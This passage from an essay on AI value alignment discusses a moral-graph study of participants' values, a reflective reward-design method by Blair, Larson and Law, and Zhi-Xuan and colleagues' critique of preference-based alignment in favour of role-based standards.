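About 89% of participants said the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position in the graph. About 70% said they learned something about other people's values. The researchers also looked at "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by participants who had considered or had an abortion. Its PageRank position rose as they counted more participants, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without choosing the experts in advance, but it is a single example.

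The survey results show that people liked the process, but not that it found their values. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple test would be to show other participants an equally good story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than wisdom. Participants were also asked what a chatbot should consider when it advises someone else. A participant who values patience with children may still shout at her own, so the graph doesn't show which of her everyday choices are lapses.

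Later work has tried to capture what one person thinks after reflection. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law (2025) had a language model talk with people about examples of an AI agent's behavior and encourage them to work out what they thought of it. A second language model used each conversation to judge new examples on that person's behalf. In studies with 30 people, its judgments were 9–12% more accurate than those of a version without the reflective conversation. Predicting someone's judgments is a better test than asking whether she enjoyed the process, but the conversation may have created some of the preferences that the system then predicted.

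Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even well-informed and carefully considered preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes what it calls the *preferentist* approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should therefore be aligned with people's preferences. One objection is that preferences leave out the "thick" content of values. For example, a ranking of honesty above tact doesn't include what honesty involves or why it matters. Another is that some values may have no common scale. The smoker may care about both her health and the friendships she made on smoking breaks, but have no number of friendships that she would consider equal to a year of life. Armstrong's weighted sum would then impose an exchange rate that she doesn't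 have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. This would sometimes let a helper act well without knowing what someone most deeply wants. A shop assistant can sell the smoker a pack when she asks for one and still refrain from sending her a discount the week after she quits. A doctor's role includes asking whether she wants help. But the standards for both roles depend partly on what she wants, so the doctor still has to decide how much to believe her when she says she wishes she could stop.
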